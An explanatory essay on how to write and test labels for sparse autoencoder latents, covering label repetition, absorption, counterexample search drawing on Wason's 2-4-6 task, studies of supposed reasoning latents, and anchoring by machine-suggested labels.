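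Some latents fire on several unrelated things, and a label broad enough to cover them all is uninformative. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes an automated method that gives each unit several labels. The method takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent of a unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster. For a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had marked as possibly having one meaning, the labels included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. The method always produces five clusters, so five labels are not in themselves evidence of five meanings. The researchers therefore measure how similar the labels are. The method also excludes weak activations. An interpreter working by hand can still write two short labels where one would have to be vague.

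### One label on 101 latents

The best evidence on broad hand-written labels comes from a set of latents in two small language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced how latents work together in particular tasks and released their labels. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted how often those labels repeat.

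The 722 latents in the count have only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1 percent of the latents share their label with at least one other. The labels average 2.98 words. The most common label, "plural nouns", appears on 101 latents. In the table, a site is one component of the network at one layer.

| Label | Latents | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 101 | 18 |
| "plural animate nouns" | 36 | 15 |
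| "promotes singular verbs" | 25 | 6 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |

McCann also measures how much a label reveals about which latent it belongs to. Imagine four latents, one of which somebody has picked at random. Finding out which one takes two yes-or-no questions, or 2 bits of information. If two of the latents have the label "plural nouns" and the other two "singular verbs", hearing the label reduces the candidates from four to two. The label has supplied 1 bit and left 1 bit of uncertainty. If three latents had the first label and one the second, the average uncertainty left would be $\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 1 \approx 1.19$ bits, so the labels would supply only about 0.81. In general, for $N$ latents of which $n_a$ have the label $a$, the labels supply

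$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

bits. For the 722 latents, the maximum is 9.50 bits, and the labels supply 6.65, or 70 percent. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven latents.

This measures how distinct the labels are, not how accurate they are. A person who gave all 722 latents different but false labels would score the full 9.50 bits. A low figure therefore can't show that any particular label is over-broad.

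The notes attached to some labels are more direct evidence. Of the 722 latents, 70 have a note, and McCann found hedging words such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except" in 39 of these. Notes on latents labelled "plural nouns" mention "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts". If a latent fires on plural nouns only in algebra, the label "plural nouns" has very low precision, and the note's writer noticed the narrower pattern but left it out of the label.

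Not all 39 hedges are of this kind. "Except" suggests that some texts fit the label without making the latent fire, while "mostly" may mean that the latent also fires on something else, which lowers recall instead. Other notes on "plural nouns", such as the one that mentions "multiple languages", make the label broader. Only about a tenth of the latents have any note, so the notes don't show how many of the remaining labels needed one.

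### How much of the repetition is a problem

The total of 722 leaves 24 latents unaccounted for. McCann gives 470 labelled latents for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, which makes 747, or 746 after removing the one duplicated entry McCann mentions. The missing 24 can't change the main result by much. If all of them had labels that appeared nowhere else, the proportion of latents with a shared label would fall to about 79 percent. If each matched a different label that currently appears once, it would rise to about 86 percent.

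The choice of latents has a bigger effect. Marks and colleagues studied, among other things, how Pythia chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "has" or "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They selected the latents that most influenced this choice, and such latents often relate to grammatical number. The ten most common labels all concern grammatical number. They cover 281 latents and, by the formula above, account for about 2.0 of the 2.85 bits of remaining uncertainty. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93. Labels would probably repeat much less in a random sample of latents. McCann notes that the Gemma labels repeat more than the Pythia ones largely because more of the Gemma latents concern the same few ideas.

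Counting only identically worded labels as repeats can understate how often labels repeat. "Promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different labels, though it is hard to see how they differ. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat more than these hand-written ones, but has not tested this. Machine-written labels are often longer, so exact repeats may well be rarer among them even if the labels are just as vague.

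Latents at different layers may also have the same label because they respond to the same thing. For example, a network can carry the information that a noun is plural through many layers, and an autoencoder trained at each layer could have its own latent for that information. McCann acknowledges this possibility and points out that 60 of the 106 repeated labels appear at more than one layer. The label and the layer together may be enough to tell those latents apart.

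But this can't explain all the repetition. If the counts keep the two models separate, the 101 "plural nouns" latents average between five and six per site, and all ten "she" latents belong to the same dictionary. Training penalises activity, so ten latents that always fired together on "she" would be wasteful, and they more likely fire on different uses of the word. If five latents divided the plural nouns in a corpus equally, the label "plural nouns" would have a recall of 1 for each of them but a precision of only 0.2. Repeated labels within a single dictionary are therefore a good reason to go back to the examples. McCann proposes a score for how well a label separates a latent from similar ones, but an interpreter can begin by comparing the examples for two of the "she" latents.

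Short labels can also describe the wrong property of the examples. In a separate exercise, Marks and colleagues recruited machine learning researchers to describe latents and rate their interpretability. The raters often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as plural nouns. For a latent that fires on plural nouns in political articles, the label "politics" would be too broad, because it covers whole articles when the latent fires on only a few words in them. The label might also be too narrow, if the latent fires on plural nouns in recipes too.

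### When the latent misses its own concept

Reading examples at every activation strength doesn't help with some latents. Tian and colleagues found 82 that had clear examples but often didn't fire on new texts that a language model wrote to resemble those examples. They define a latent's sensitivity as the share of such texts on which it fires.

Tian and colleagues describe the result as what one would measure with a perfect label, one specific enough to produce texts indistinguishable from the examples. Real labels are usually less specific. In preliminary experiments, they gave the language model a machine-written label along with the examples, and the new texts became less likely to make the latent fire. After inspecting samples, they attributed this to labels that were sometimes too general. They give no figures for this comparison, but it is a useful warning that adding a label to the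 examples can give a worse guide to the latent than the examples alone.

Clear examples are also a poor guide to sensitivity. Across the 2,061 latents from the dictionary of about a million, the correlation between sensitivity and a standard automated interpretability score was 0.24. Tian and colleagues think some of the disagreement comes from noise in that score, because latents with high sensitivity and low scores often looked interpretable when the researchers read their examples.

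The Gemma dictionaries range from about 65,000 to a million latents, and average sensitivity was lower in the larger ones. Tian and colleagues found the same decline across seven other types of sparse autoencoder. However, their filter removed 51 percent of latents from the smallest Gemma dictionaries and 79 percent from the largest, so the averages are for rather different selections of latents.

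Larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in their dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven more specific ones in the dictionary of 34 million. "San Francisco" might be a good label in the smallest dictionary but far too broad for any of the eleven. An interpreter who moves to a larger dictionary should therefore check the old labels before reusing them.

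An interpreter might see from the examples that each of the eleven San Francisco latents has its own speciality. Chanin and colleagues, as summarised by Tian and colleagues, use the term "absorption" for gaps such as a mathematics latent not activating on algebra. These gaps are harder to notice because the latent's examples still look general.

The penalty used in training explains why gaps form. Suppose that a language model represents mathematics by a direction $\mathbf{m}$ and algebra by a direction $\mathbf{a}$, at right angles to each other and each of length 1, and that a text about algebra contains both, $\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}$. An autoencoder could rebuild this from a mathematics latent and an algebra latent, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. Or it could use a single algebra latent that points halfway between the two directions:

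$$\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a} = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The single latent rebuilds the text's activations just as exactly with an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the second solution, in which the mathematics latent does not fire on algebra. That latent still fires on geometry and calculus, so "mathematics" looks like the obvious label.

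An interpreter can look for such gaps by checking the latents whose directions are closest to the one being labelled. Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco sites, close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Such neighbours suggest which texts to try. An interpreter who found an algebra latent near the mathematics latent could test whether the mathematics latent fires on an equation. But a close neighbour does not by itself show that there is a gap. Tian and colleagues found almost no relation between a latent's sensitivity and its similarity to its nearest neighbour (the correlation was 0.06). If the test reveals a gap, the label should mention it, even if that makes the label clumsy.

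### One latent at three breadths

How much of this detail a label needs depends on who will use it. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. One latent that influenced the classifier responds to female-related words in biographies of women and makes the model more likely to produce words such as "husband" and "née". An interpreter could label it "gender", "words about women" or "female-related words in biographies of women".

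The label "gender" is specific enough for deciding whether a classifier that predicts professions should use a latent. Marks and colleagues inspected 67 latents and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to a person's profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying professions rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, while the rate at which its answers matched the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance. Each latent was either kept or switched off, so a more detailed label would have added little. A label such as "biographical details" would have been too broad even for this purpose, because it would also fit a latent for nursing terms, which the researchers kept.

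"Words about women" is a better label than "gender" for a circuit diagram or a search. The same classifier also used latents for gendered names and pronouns, and if all of them were labelled "gender", a reader couldn't tell which ones made "nurse" a more likely answer.

The longest label suits anyone who needs to predict when the latent will fire, for example to use it as a monitor or compare it with its neighbours. It is also the easiest label to prove wrong. If the latent fires just as strongly on "her husband" in a novel, the label should not mention biographies. If it does not fire on "her sister" in a biography, the label is still too broad.

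## Looking for cases that count against the label

An interpreter can type "her sister" into a test box in a few seconds, but has to think of it first. People who already have a guess tend to think of cases that should fit it, which can expose only some mistakes.

### Three numbers and a rule

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To find the rule, they wrote down more sets of three numbers, each with a reason for choosing it, and learned after each one whether it followed the rule. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

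The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A common first guess was that the numbers go up by two, and students tested it on sets such as 8, 10, 12. Every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so the answer was always yes, and no number of these tests could have shown a student that the guess was wrong.

Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement, after trying eight sets on average, while the 22 who first announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. Wason also compared each written reason with the sets the student tried afterward. The successful students averaged 1.79 sets that conflicted with a reason for every set that agreed with it, and the others averaged 0.24.

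A set shows that the guess "going up by two" is too narrow only if it breaks the guess and still gets a "yes", as 2, 4, 7 does. Getting a "no" for a set like 6, 4, 2 was not enough to correct the guess, because that set breaks both the guess and the real rule.

After students heard that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it more than half the time. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing that they had changed it. Wason compares this to magical thinking, in which people assume that a spell failed because they mispronounced it. An interpreter does much the same thing by changing the label "coffee" to "coffee-related content" after a surprising result.

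Psychologists often cite the experiment as evidence of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that the students were using a "positive test strategy", testing cases where one expects to find the property. The strategy failed because every set that fit the guess also fit the real rule, which was broader. If the real rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the guess "going up by two" would have been too broad, and a set that fits it, such as 1, 3, 5, would have got a "no" and exposed the mistake. Sets that break the guess could not have exposed it, since they all break the real rule too.

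To check whether a label is too broad, an interpreter needs to test more texts that fit it. The usual lesson from Wason's experiment, to try something that doesn't fit the guess, helps only when the guess is too narrow.

Klayman and Ha also describe a variation by Tweney and colleagues that changed only the words used for feedback. Each set of numbers was now either "DAX" (increasing) or "MED" (anything else). Participants tried even fewer sets that they expected to break their rule, but they solved the task much more often. This was because they treated MED as a second rule and tested that as well. An interpreter could similarly write a second label for the texts that most resemble a latent's examples but don't activate it. The benefit for latents is only a guess, but the interpreter would at least have to look at those texts.

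### Four checks on a label

The table applies this logic to latents, using an invented latent with the label "coffee".

| Check | Example of a text | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Read strong firings and see whether they fit the label | A review of an espresso bar | Neither error reliably |
| Read weak firings and see whether they fit the label | A passage about tea on which the latent fires faintly | Over-narrow label |
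| Choose texts because they fit the label and see whether the latent fires | "The café ran out of beans", on which the latent is silent | Over-broad label |
| Try near misses just outside the label and see whether the latent fires | "They carried the coffin", on which the latent fires | Over-narrow label |

Texts that make a latent fire strongly can't reveal that its label is too broad, as the subway example showed. They could reveal that it is too narrow, but the interpreter usually wrote the label to fit those texts. Texts that make the latent fire weakly are more likely to include something the label leaves out, as the landmarks did for the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

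Near misses test for the same error as weak firings. An interpreter can write a near miss that doesn't occur in the corpus, which helps when the corpus is small, but weak firings can reveal something the interpreter would never have thought to try.

Texts that fit the label are the easiest to invent, but people tend to invent typical examples. The sentence "I drink coffee every morning" can't distinguish a latent for coffee from one for hot drinks, breakfast or the word "coffee". The texts should cover the whole range of the label, including espresso machines, coffee prices and the colour of a coffee stain.

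If there is time for only one of these checks, the choice can depend on which error would be worse. Klayman and Ha contrast a personnel director, who mainly fears hiring somebody incompetent, with a doctor dealing with a serious infectious disease, who mainly fears missing a case. Someone building a monitor for harmful requests should test texts that fit the label, because the dangerous error is missing a harmful request. Someone who plans to switch a latent off should try near misses first, since doing so will also affect any texts that activate the latent but don't fit the label.

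### How random texts hide an over-broad label

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a corpus has 1,000,000 passages. A latent fires on 2,000 of them, its label fits 20,000, and 1,900 passages are in both groups. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1{,}900}{2{,}000} = 95\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1{,}900}{20{,}000} = 9.5\%$$

The label is far too broad, since the latent is silent on more than nine in ten of the passages that fit it.

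Suppose someone tests the label on 100 firing passages and 100 silent ones picked at random, predicting that the latent fires whenever a passage fits the label. The prediction is right for about 95 of the firing passages. Only 18,100 (1.8 percent) of the 998,000 silent passages in the corpus fit the label, so the prediction is right for about 98 of the 100 silent ones. Overall, the predictions are right for about 97 percent of the passages tested.

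A label with the same recall and perfect precision would be right 97.5 percent of the time. The test therefore barely distinguishes a label whose predictions of firing are almost always correct from one whose predictions of firing are usually wrong.

If the 100 silent passages are all chosen to fit the label, the broad label gets every one of them wrong. It is right on 95 passages out of 200, or 47.5 percent. The precise label would still score 97.5 percent on the same passages. (The figure of 47.5 percent describes the label's performance on deliberately difficult passages, so it doesn't estimate how often the label is right in the corpus.)

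The next table shows how often a single passage would count against this label, depending on how the interpreter picked it. The interpreter picks at random within each group.

| The interpreter picks a passage that | It counts against the label if | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| fits the label | the latent is silent | 90.5% |
| makes the latent fire | it doesn't fit the label | 5% |
| leaves the latent silent | it fits the label | 1.8% |
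| doesn't fit the label | the latent fires | 0.01% |

Klayman and Ha explain why the first row is so much better than the last. Let $f$ be the share of passages on which the latent fires and $\ell$ the share that fit the label. Let $z^+$ be the chance that a fitting passage leaves the latent silent, and $z^-$ the chance that a passage outside the label makes it fire. Their algebra gives

$$z^+ = \left(1 - \frac{f}{\ell}\right) + \frac{1-\ell}{\ell}\, z^-$$

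When the label fits at least as many passages as the latent fires on, the first term is zero or more. When the label also fits fewer than half of all passages, the number multiplying $z^-$ is greater than 1. Latents fire rarely, so most labels that are not too narrow meet both conditions, and an exception is then more likely to turn up among passages that fit the label than among those that don't. In Wason's task, the guess covered far fewer sets than the rule did, so the argument didn't apply.

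The last row of the table also shows why interpreters need to test near misses. An interpreter who picked passages at random from outside this label would need to test about 9,800 to find one that made the latent fire.

### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* found that several labels a language model had written for latents in Llama 3.1 8B failed simple tests. One latent, from layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee". In a sample text, it fired on both "coffee shop" and "coffin", which share the token "coff".

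They then suppressed the latent while the model completed a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The unmodified model immediately wrote about a coffin, but with the latent suppressed it used words such as "casket" instead. The model still produced the idea without the word, which supports the reading that the latent responds to a string of letters.

A latent labelled as being about Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", fired just as readily on text about a photographer adjusting a camera's exposure. These near misses showed that both labels were too narrow. The label 'the word "exposure"' would cover the camera example, although it looks less interesting than the original.

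The most instructive example is a latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The researchers tested it with pairs of short phrases that differed by one word. It fired after "cup of" and "drank", whether the drink was coffee or poison, but didn't fire on the word "coffee" alone. The label is therefore both too broad and too narrow. Something like 'whatever follows "cup of" or "drank"' would be more accurate, though the paper didn't test that label on further texts.

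The effect of one of these discoveries on a label's recall depends on the corpus. If "coffee" occurs twenty times as often as "coffin" and the latent always fires on both, the label "references to coffee" still has a recall of about 95 percent. A search for coffee would work nearly as well as before, but the claim that the model has a concept of coffee at this point in the network would lose its support.

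This label may also be over-broad, but the paper describes the latent inconsistently. It first describes the latent as firing on related terms and on "coff" more generally, but later as firing on "coff" and not on related terms. If the later description is right, the latent does not fire on "espresso", and the label's precision is low too.

These cases can't show how common such errors are, because the researchers chose them as warnings against generalising from a few good examples. They also report latents that matched their labels well, including one for regret and sadness. But they needed only a sentence or two to expose each bad label, so it is reasonable to expect interpreters to try similar tests.

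### Latents for "reasoning"

The largest search for counterexamples concerns latents that supposedly represent reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers have looked for latents that fire more on such text than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether latents found this way represent reasoning. These latents were selected by a statistical comparison and not labelled by hand, but in effect they all received the label "reasoning".

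The team studied 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning texts. In each, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each latent, they found the tokens on which it fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text. Their methods included placing three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, and adding them with the words that usually come before them.

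They measured the effect as

$$d = \frac{\text{mean activation with the tokens} - \text{mean activation without them}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

and counted a value of at least 0.8 as a large effect and a value below 0.2 as negligible. Depending on the configuration, between 45 and 90 percent of the latents showed at least a small effect.

That range includes some weak cases. Among the 1,400 candidates in the fourteen configurations of the main results, the effect was large for 614 (44 percent), medium for 167, small for 255, and negligible for 364. A latent can count twice if it separated both collections of reasoning texts. The classification also uses the largest effect from all the insertion methods, which makes a small effect easier to reach by chance, so 44 percent is the safer figure to remember.

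Ma and colleagues then took up to 20 of the remaining latents from each configuration, 248 in total. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each latent detected and write two kinds of counterexample. The first was a text without reasoning that matched the guessed pattern, and it had to activate the latent at more than half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that had strongly activated the latent, and it had to keep the meaning while bringing the activation below 5 percent of that maximum. The model had ten rounds to find three of each.

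None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent, and the procedure classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something else. Many fired on phrases used to announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or on formal wording such as "We are given". The label "reasoning" was too narrow, because these latents also fired on texts that contained such phrases but no reasoning, and too broad, because they stopped firing when reasoning was paraphrased in certain ways.

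Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. They model the activations of a reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is a cue that recurs in many reasoning texts, such as the word "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread over $k-1$ other directions. If the penalty on total activation has strength $\lambda$, the best sparse code reduces every amount by $\lambda/2$ and sets any amount smaller than that to zero. The cue lies in one direction and easily survives. The varied part lies thinly across many directions, so most of it disappears.

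For instance, take $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k - 1 = 900$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9. Each of the other 900 amounts is typically about $1/\sqrt{900} \approx 0.03$, well below the cut-off of 0.1. By the theorem in the paper, less than 0.3 percent of their total squared size remains on average. This idealised model fixes the dictionary in advance and doesn't describe how autoencoders train, but it gives some reason to think a latent for "wait" is more likely than a latent for reasoning.

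The count of zero out of 248 needs careful interpretation because the definition of a genuine reasoning latent is deliberately strict, and ten rounds of searching can find exceptions that hardly ever occur in real text. The main results don't include a comparison group of latents with well-established labels, so it is hard to tell how many good labels would also have failed. Even the Arabic-script latent from *Towards Monosemanticity* did not fire on some Arabic prefixes. Ma and colleagues limit their claim to single latents chosen by this kind of comparison, and they accept that reasoning could be spread across many latents. The insertion results don't depend on the strict definition, and they already give a good reason not to label a latent "reasoning" just because it fires on reasoning texts.

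### Where to find negative cases

A negative case is a text on which the latent doesn't fire. Random texts are the easiest to collect. They can reveal a label so broad that it fits much of the corpus, but as the worked example showed, they seldom test anything subtler. EleutherAI likewise considers random counterexamples a weak signal for precision and expects the problem to worsen as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

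Random selection is still useful among texts that fit the label, because it gives an unbiased estimate of precision. But those texts can be hard to collect. In the worked example, only one passage in 50 fits the label, so finding 20 by random sampling would mean reading about 1,000. A keyword search is faster but misses passages that use other words. For example, a search for "coffee" would miss passages that mention only espresso.

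If a latent doesn't fire on a text that resembles its examples, that text is harder to dismiss as evidence against the label. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similarity to find close negative sentences for testing machine-written labels, which they say tend to be too broad. They report that such sentences falsify labels more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. For an interpreter working by hand, the main problem is that a similar text may not fit the label, in which case the latent's failure to fire is consistent with the label. The interpreter should therefore decide whether each text fits before seeing whether the latent fires.

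Hand-written pairs can show which part of a text affects a latent's activation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* compared "coffee from Africa" with "zebras from Africa" for a latent labelled as being about coffee and its origins. The latent fired on "Africa" only in the first phrase. The phrases are otherwise identical, so the difference must come from "coffee", which supports the label. Inserting tokens into web text, as in the reasoning study, produces such pairs in bulk.

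An interpreter can only write pairs for differences they think of. Somebody who has never considered spelling won't try "coffin". Language models can help by suggesting texts, but their suggestions also tend to follow patterns. EleutherAI gives the example of a label about the word "stop", for which a model might write only sentences with "don't" and none with "won't". A feature can also respond differently to short phrases than to ordinary text, and the coffee tests used only a few words of context.

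Test cases can also come from the dictionary itself. EleutherAI finds latents with nearly the same direction as the one being tested and uses the texts on which those neighbours fire. This tests whether the label is precise enough to distinguish the latent from similar ones.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested the labels of five latents about coffee, all from layer 18. The researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture", and measured how strongly all five latents fired on each list. If the labels distinguished the latents, each latent should have responded most strongly to its own list relative to the others. Only two of the five did. The lists were short and hand-picked, but the activations didn't show the differences that the labels implied.

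Each source makes up for a weakness in another. A reasonable routine starts with a few hand-written pairs that test the most plausible rival guess, then turns to texts from one or two neighbouring latents to find differences the interpreter missed. A random sample of texts that fit the label can wait until the wording is settled, since it is meant to measure the label rather than improve it.

### When an exception may be noise

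When a text fits the label but the latent doesn't fire on it, the interpreter can attribute the mismatch to noise in the latent. This is often reasonable, because no label could predict every gap in a latent's firing or every weak firing caused by interference.

Klayman and Ha considered the same problem for hypotheses in general. When even the best possible rule makes some mistakes, an exception makes a guess less likely but doesn't refute it. They recommend the test where the chance of an exception most exceeds the rate of unavoidable error. For latents, this means checking whether exceptions are more common than they would be with a good label.

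Suppose that a latent with a good label is silent on 10 percent of the texts that fit it, and a latent with an over-broad label on 50 percent. (The numbers are invented.) If $s$ of $n$ fitting texts leave the latent silent, the odds that the label is over-broad change by a factor of

$$\frac{0.5^{s}\; 0.5^{\,n-s}}{0.1^{s}\; 0.9^{\,n-s}}$$

If the interpreter tries one text and the latent does not activate, the factor against the label is 5. If the latent fails to activate on one text out of ten, the factor is about 1/40, so the ten results together support the label. If it fails on five out of ten, the factor is about 165. The objection about noise is therefore reasonable when there is one failure in ten, but very weak when there are five.

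A latent may fail to fire on some texts that fit its label even when the label is right. The interpreter can estimate how often this happens by rewriting the latent's top examples and checking whether it fires on the rewrites, as Tian and colleagues did to measure sensitivity. If the latent fails to fire on four out of ten rewrites, then four failures among ten new texts that fit the label are no reason to change the label. If it fires on all ten rewrites, those four failures probably reflect a real limit on what it responds to.

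The strength of an unexpected firing is a useful guide to whether it matters. A latent that fires on "coffin" at 2 percent of its maximum may only be picking up interference. The reasoning study's threshold of half the maximum rules out most such cases, but it is too strict for general use because it would also discard weak but consistent firings, which can belong in the label.

An interpreter who suspects that an exception is noise can also test it in different contexts, for example by putting "coffin" into ten unrelated sentences. Random errors should be scattered, so if the latent fires in nine of the sentences, the exception follows a rule that can be added to the label. The photographer's "exposure" and the cup of poison are such exceptions, because each belongs to a describable group of texts.

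An interpreter may dismiss exceptions as "noise" to keep a label, much as Wason's students kept a rejected rule by rewording it. To guard against this, the interpreter can write down, before running a test, how many exceptions would be enough to change the label. If there are fewer exceptions than that and they have nothing in common, the label can stay, with a note such as "inactive on about one in ten matching texts".

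## Working from a suggested label

A latent's page usually shows a machine-written label above the examples, so most people who check a label read it before they see the evidence. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to the site, explains that users can vote on these labels or add their own. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin (2025) says the labels help people understand a latent quickly without reading its top examples, but admits that machine labelling often fails.

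### What a suggestion makes the reader look for

Neuronpedia lists three machine-written labels for one unit of a transcoder (not a sparse autoencoder) for Gemma 2 2B. The first is "bracketed citation numbers within texts", the second is "say number 8", and the third is a longer phrase about citation numbers in academic papers.

A reader who starts from the top label will check whether the highlighted tokens are in citations, and will probably be satisfied if most of them are. But Lin reports that the token right after the strongest firing was "8" every time. Activations at each token don't depend on later text, so the unit may be helping to predict the 8. A reader who starts from "say number 8" will look one token to the right of the highlight and see the 8s immediately.

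If the unit fires only where an 8 is likely to come next, "citation numbers" is over-broad. "Say number 8" may be over-broad too, since the unit might not fire before an 8 in a price or a phone number. To find out, an interpreter could type a list of references that stops just before number 8, another that stops before number 5, and a price whose next digit should be 8. An interpreter who had only the top label in mind would have little reason to try any of these.

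Two of the three labels mention citations, but their agreement is weak evidence. Two different language models wrote them using the same method. That method focuses on the tokens where a unit fires, so both labels could easily miss a pattern in the tokens that follow.

### Three effects of a first answer

Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgement. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it as making estimates "biased toward the initially presented values" (quoted in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, 2024). This can happen even when the initial value is irrelevant. In a common test, researchers ask people whether some quantity is above or below a given number, then ask them to estimate it. If their estimates differ from those of people who never saw the number, the number has acted as an anchor.

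A suggested label can affect an interpreter in at least three ways. The interpreter may adopt it unchanged, as with "citation numbers". Or the interpreter may notice a problem but adjust the label too little, ending up with "citation numbers in medical papers". The suggestion can also narrow the search, so that the interpreter tries one citation after another and never looks at the next token.

Warning people that suggested labels are often wrong might discourage them from adopting one. It would probably do less to keep a label from narrowing their search, because a sceptical reader can test a suggestion thoroughly and still consider only the evidence that bears on it.

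### The nearest evidence on latents

No published experiment appears to have compared how people label latents with and without a suggested label. The closest evidence is a case study in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Three researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders judged machine-written labels for latents in Gemma 2 9B, but did not write their own. Three language models had each described each latent, and the software grouped similar phrases from these descriptions and displayed one phrase for each group.

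Two of the researchers formed their own idea from the examples before they read these phrases. The third read the phrases first. For one latent, this researcher read "missing", searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the descriptions. The researcher later looked more closely, found the idea expressed in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the verdict. The same happened with two more latents. Kim and colleagues attribute the three reversals to anchoring and report no such bias in the two who began with the examples.

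This researcher rejected a good description, apparently because the word "missing" led them to look only for texts that expressed the idea literally. The procedure was better at exposing wrongly rejected descriptions than wrongly accepted ones, because only latents with rejected descriptions went on to another stage, where the researchers could look at them again. The study was therefore unlikely to reveal whether anyone had accepted a bad description because it came first.

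Reading the phrases first did not obviously make this researcher's work worse overall. Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts each person gave by hand with a reference set. This researcher scored 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others scored 0.60 and 0.63. We can conclude little from these small differences, because the three judged mostly different latents and one of the paper's authors had compiled the reference set with help from a language model. Only one person read the suggestions first, so the study is a plausible example of anchoring but gives no estimate of its size.

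Some projects already have reviewers start from a model's suggestion. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) had a language model and three psychologists separately judge whether each of 723 candidate latents was valid, without writing labels. The model kept 286 and the psychologists agreed on 138. The two lists shared 103 latents, so the model kept 183 that the psychologists did not. In the project's final procedure, however, a psychologist starts by reviewing the model's output. To reach the same judgments, that psychologist would have to reject many latents the model had already approved.

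### Experts and crowdworkers with suggestions

Studies of other annotation tasks have measured the effect of suggested labels. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to find the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked without suggestions and listed 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into 27. The other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4. They listed 14 and 12 topics, then settled on 12. They mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and seldom added their own.

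GPT-4's topics tended to be broad and to overlap. The experts who received them questioned such general labels at first but grew more comfortable with them as they worked. All four experts later agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these did not appear in any form on GPT-4's list, including "Policing & Surveillance", which the experts firmly defended. Each group had only two people, and the groups seem to have read different interviews, so the counts are weak evidence. Still, this part of the study is the most like labelling a latent, because the experts had to find their own words, and it suggests that people may come to accept an over-broad label they would not have written.

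In a second task, the experts assigned topics from the final list to each paragraph of new interviews. Every expert did one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4 using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. On each of the four interviews, it was between 0.09 and 0.48 higher for the expert who saw the suggestions than for the expert who didn't.

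The reported p-value, about $10^{-14}$, exaggerates the certainty of this result because its calculation assumes that the paragraphs are independent evidence, although they come from four people and four interviews. The consistent direction of the result is more persuasive than the p-value.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 410 crowdworkers. In its main part, five people marked the themes in each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40 percent of the themes GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the page presented the suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the increase.

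The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded from the data. The theme "Basing decisions on data" applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers. But they did about as well as the others on basic comprehension questions, so there is no sign that they had stopped paying attention.

Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.47 when those people had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 when they had. Researchers who evaluate machine-written labels for latents by asking people to approve them could get a similarly inflated result.

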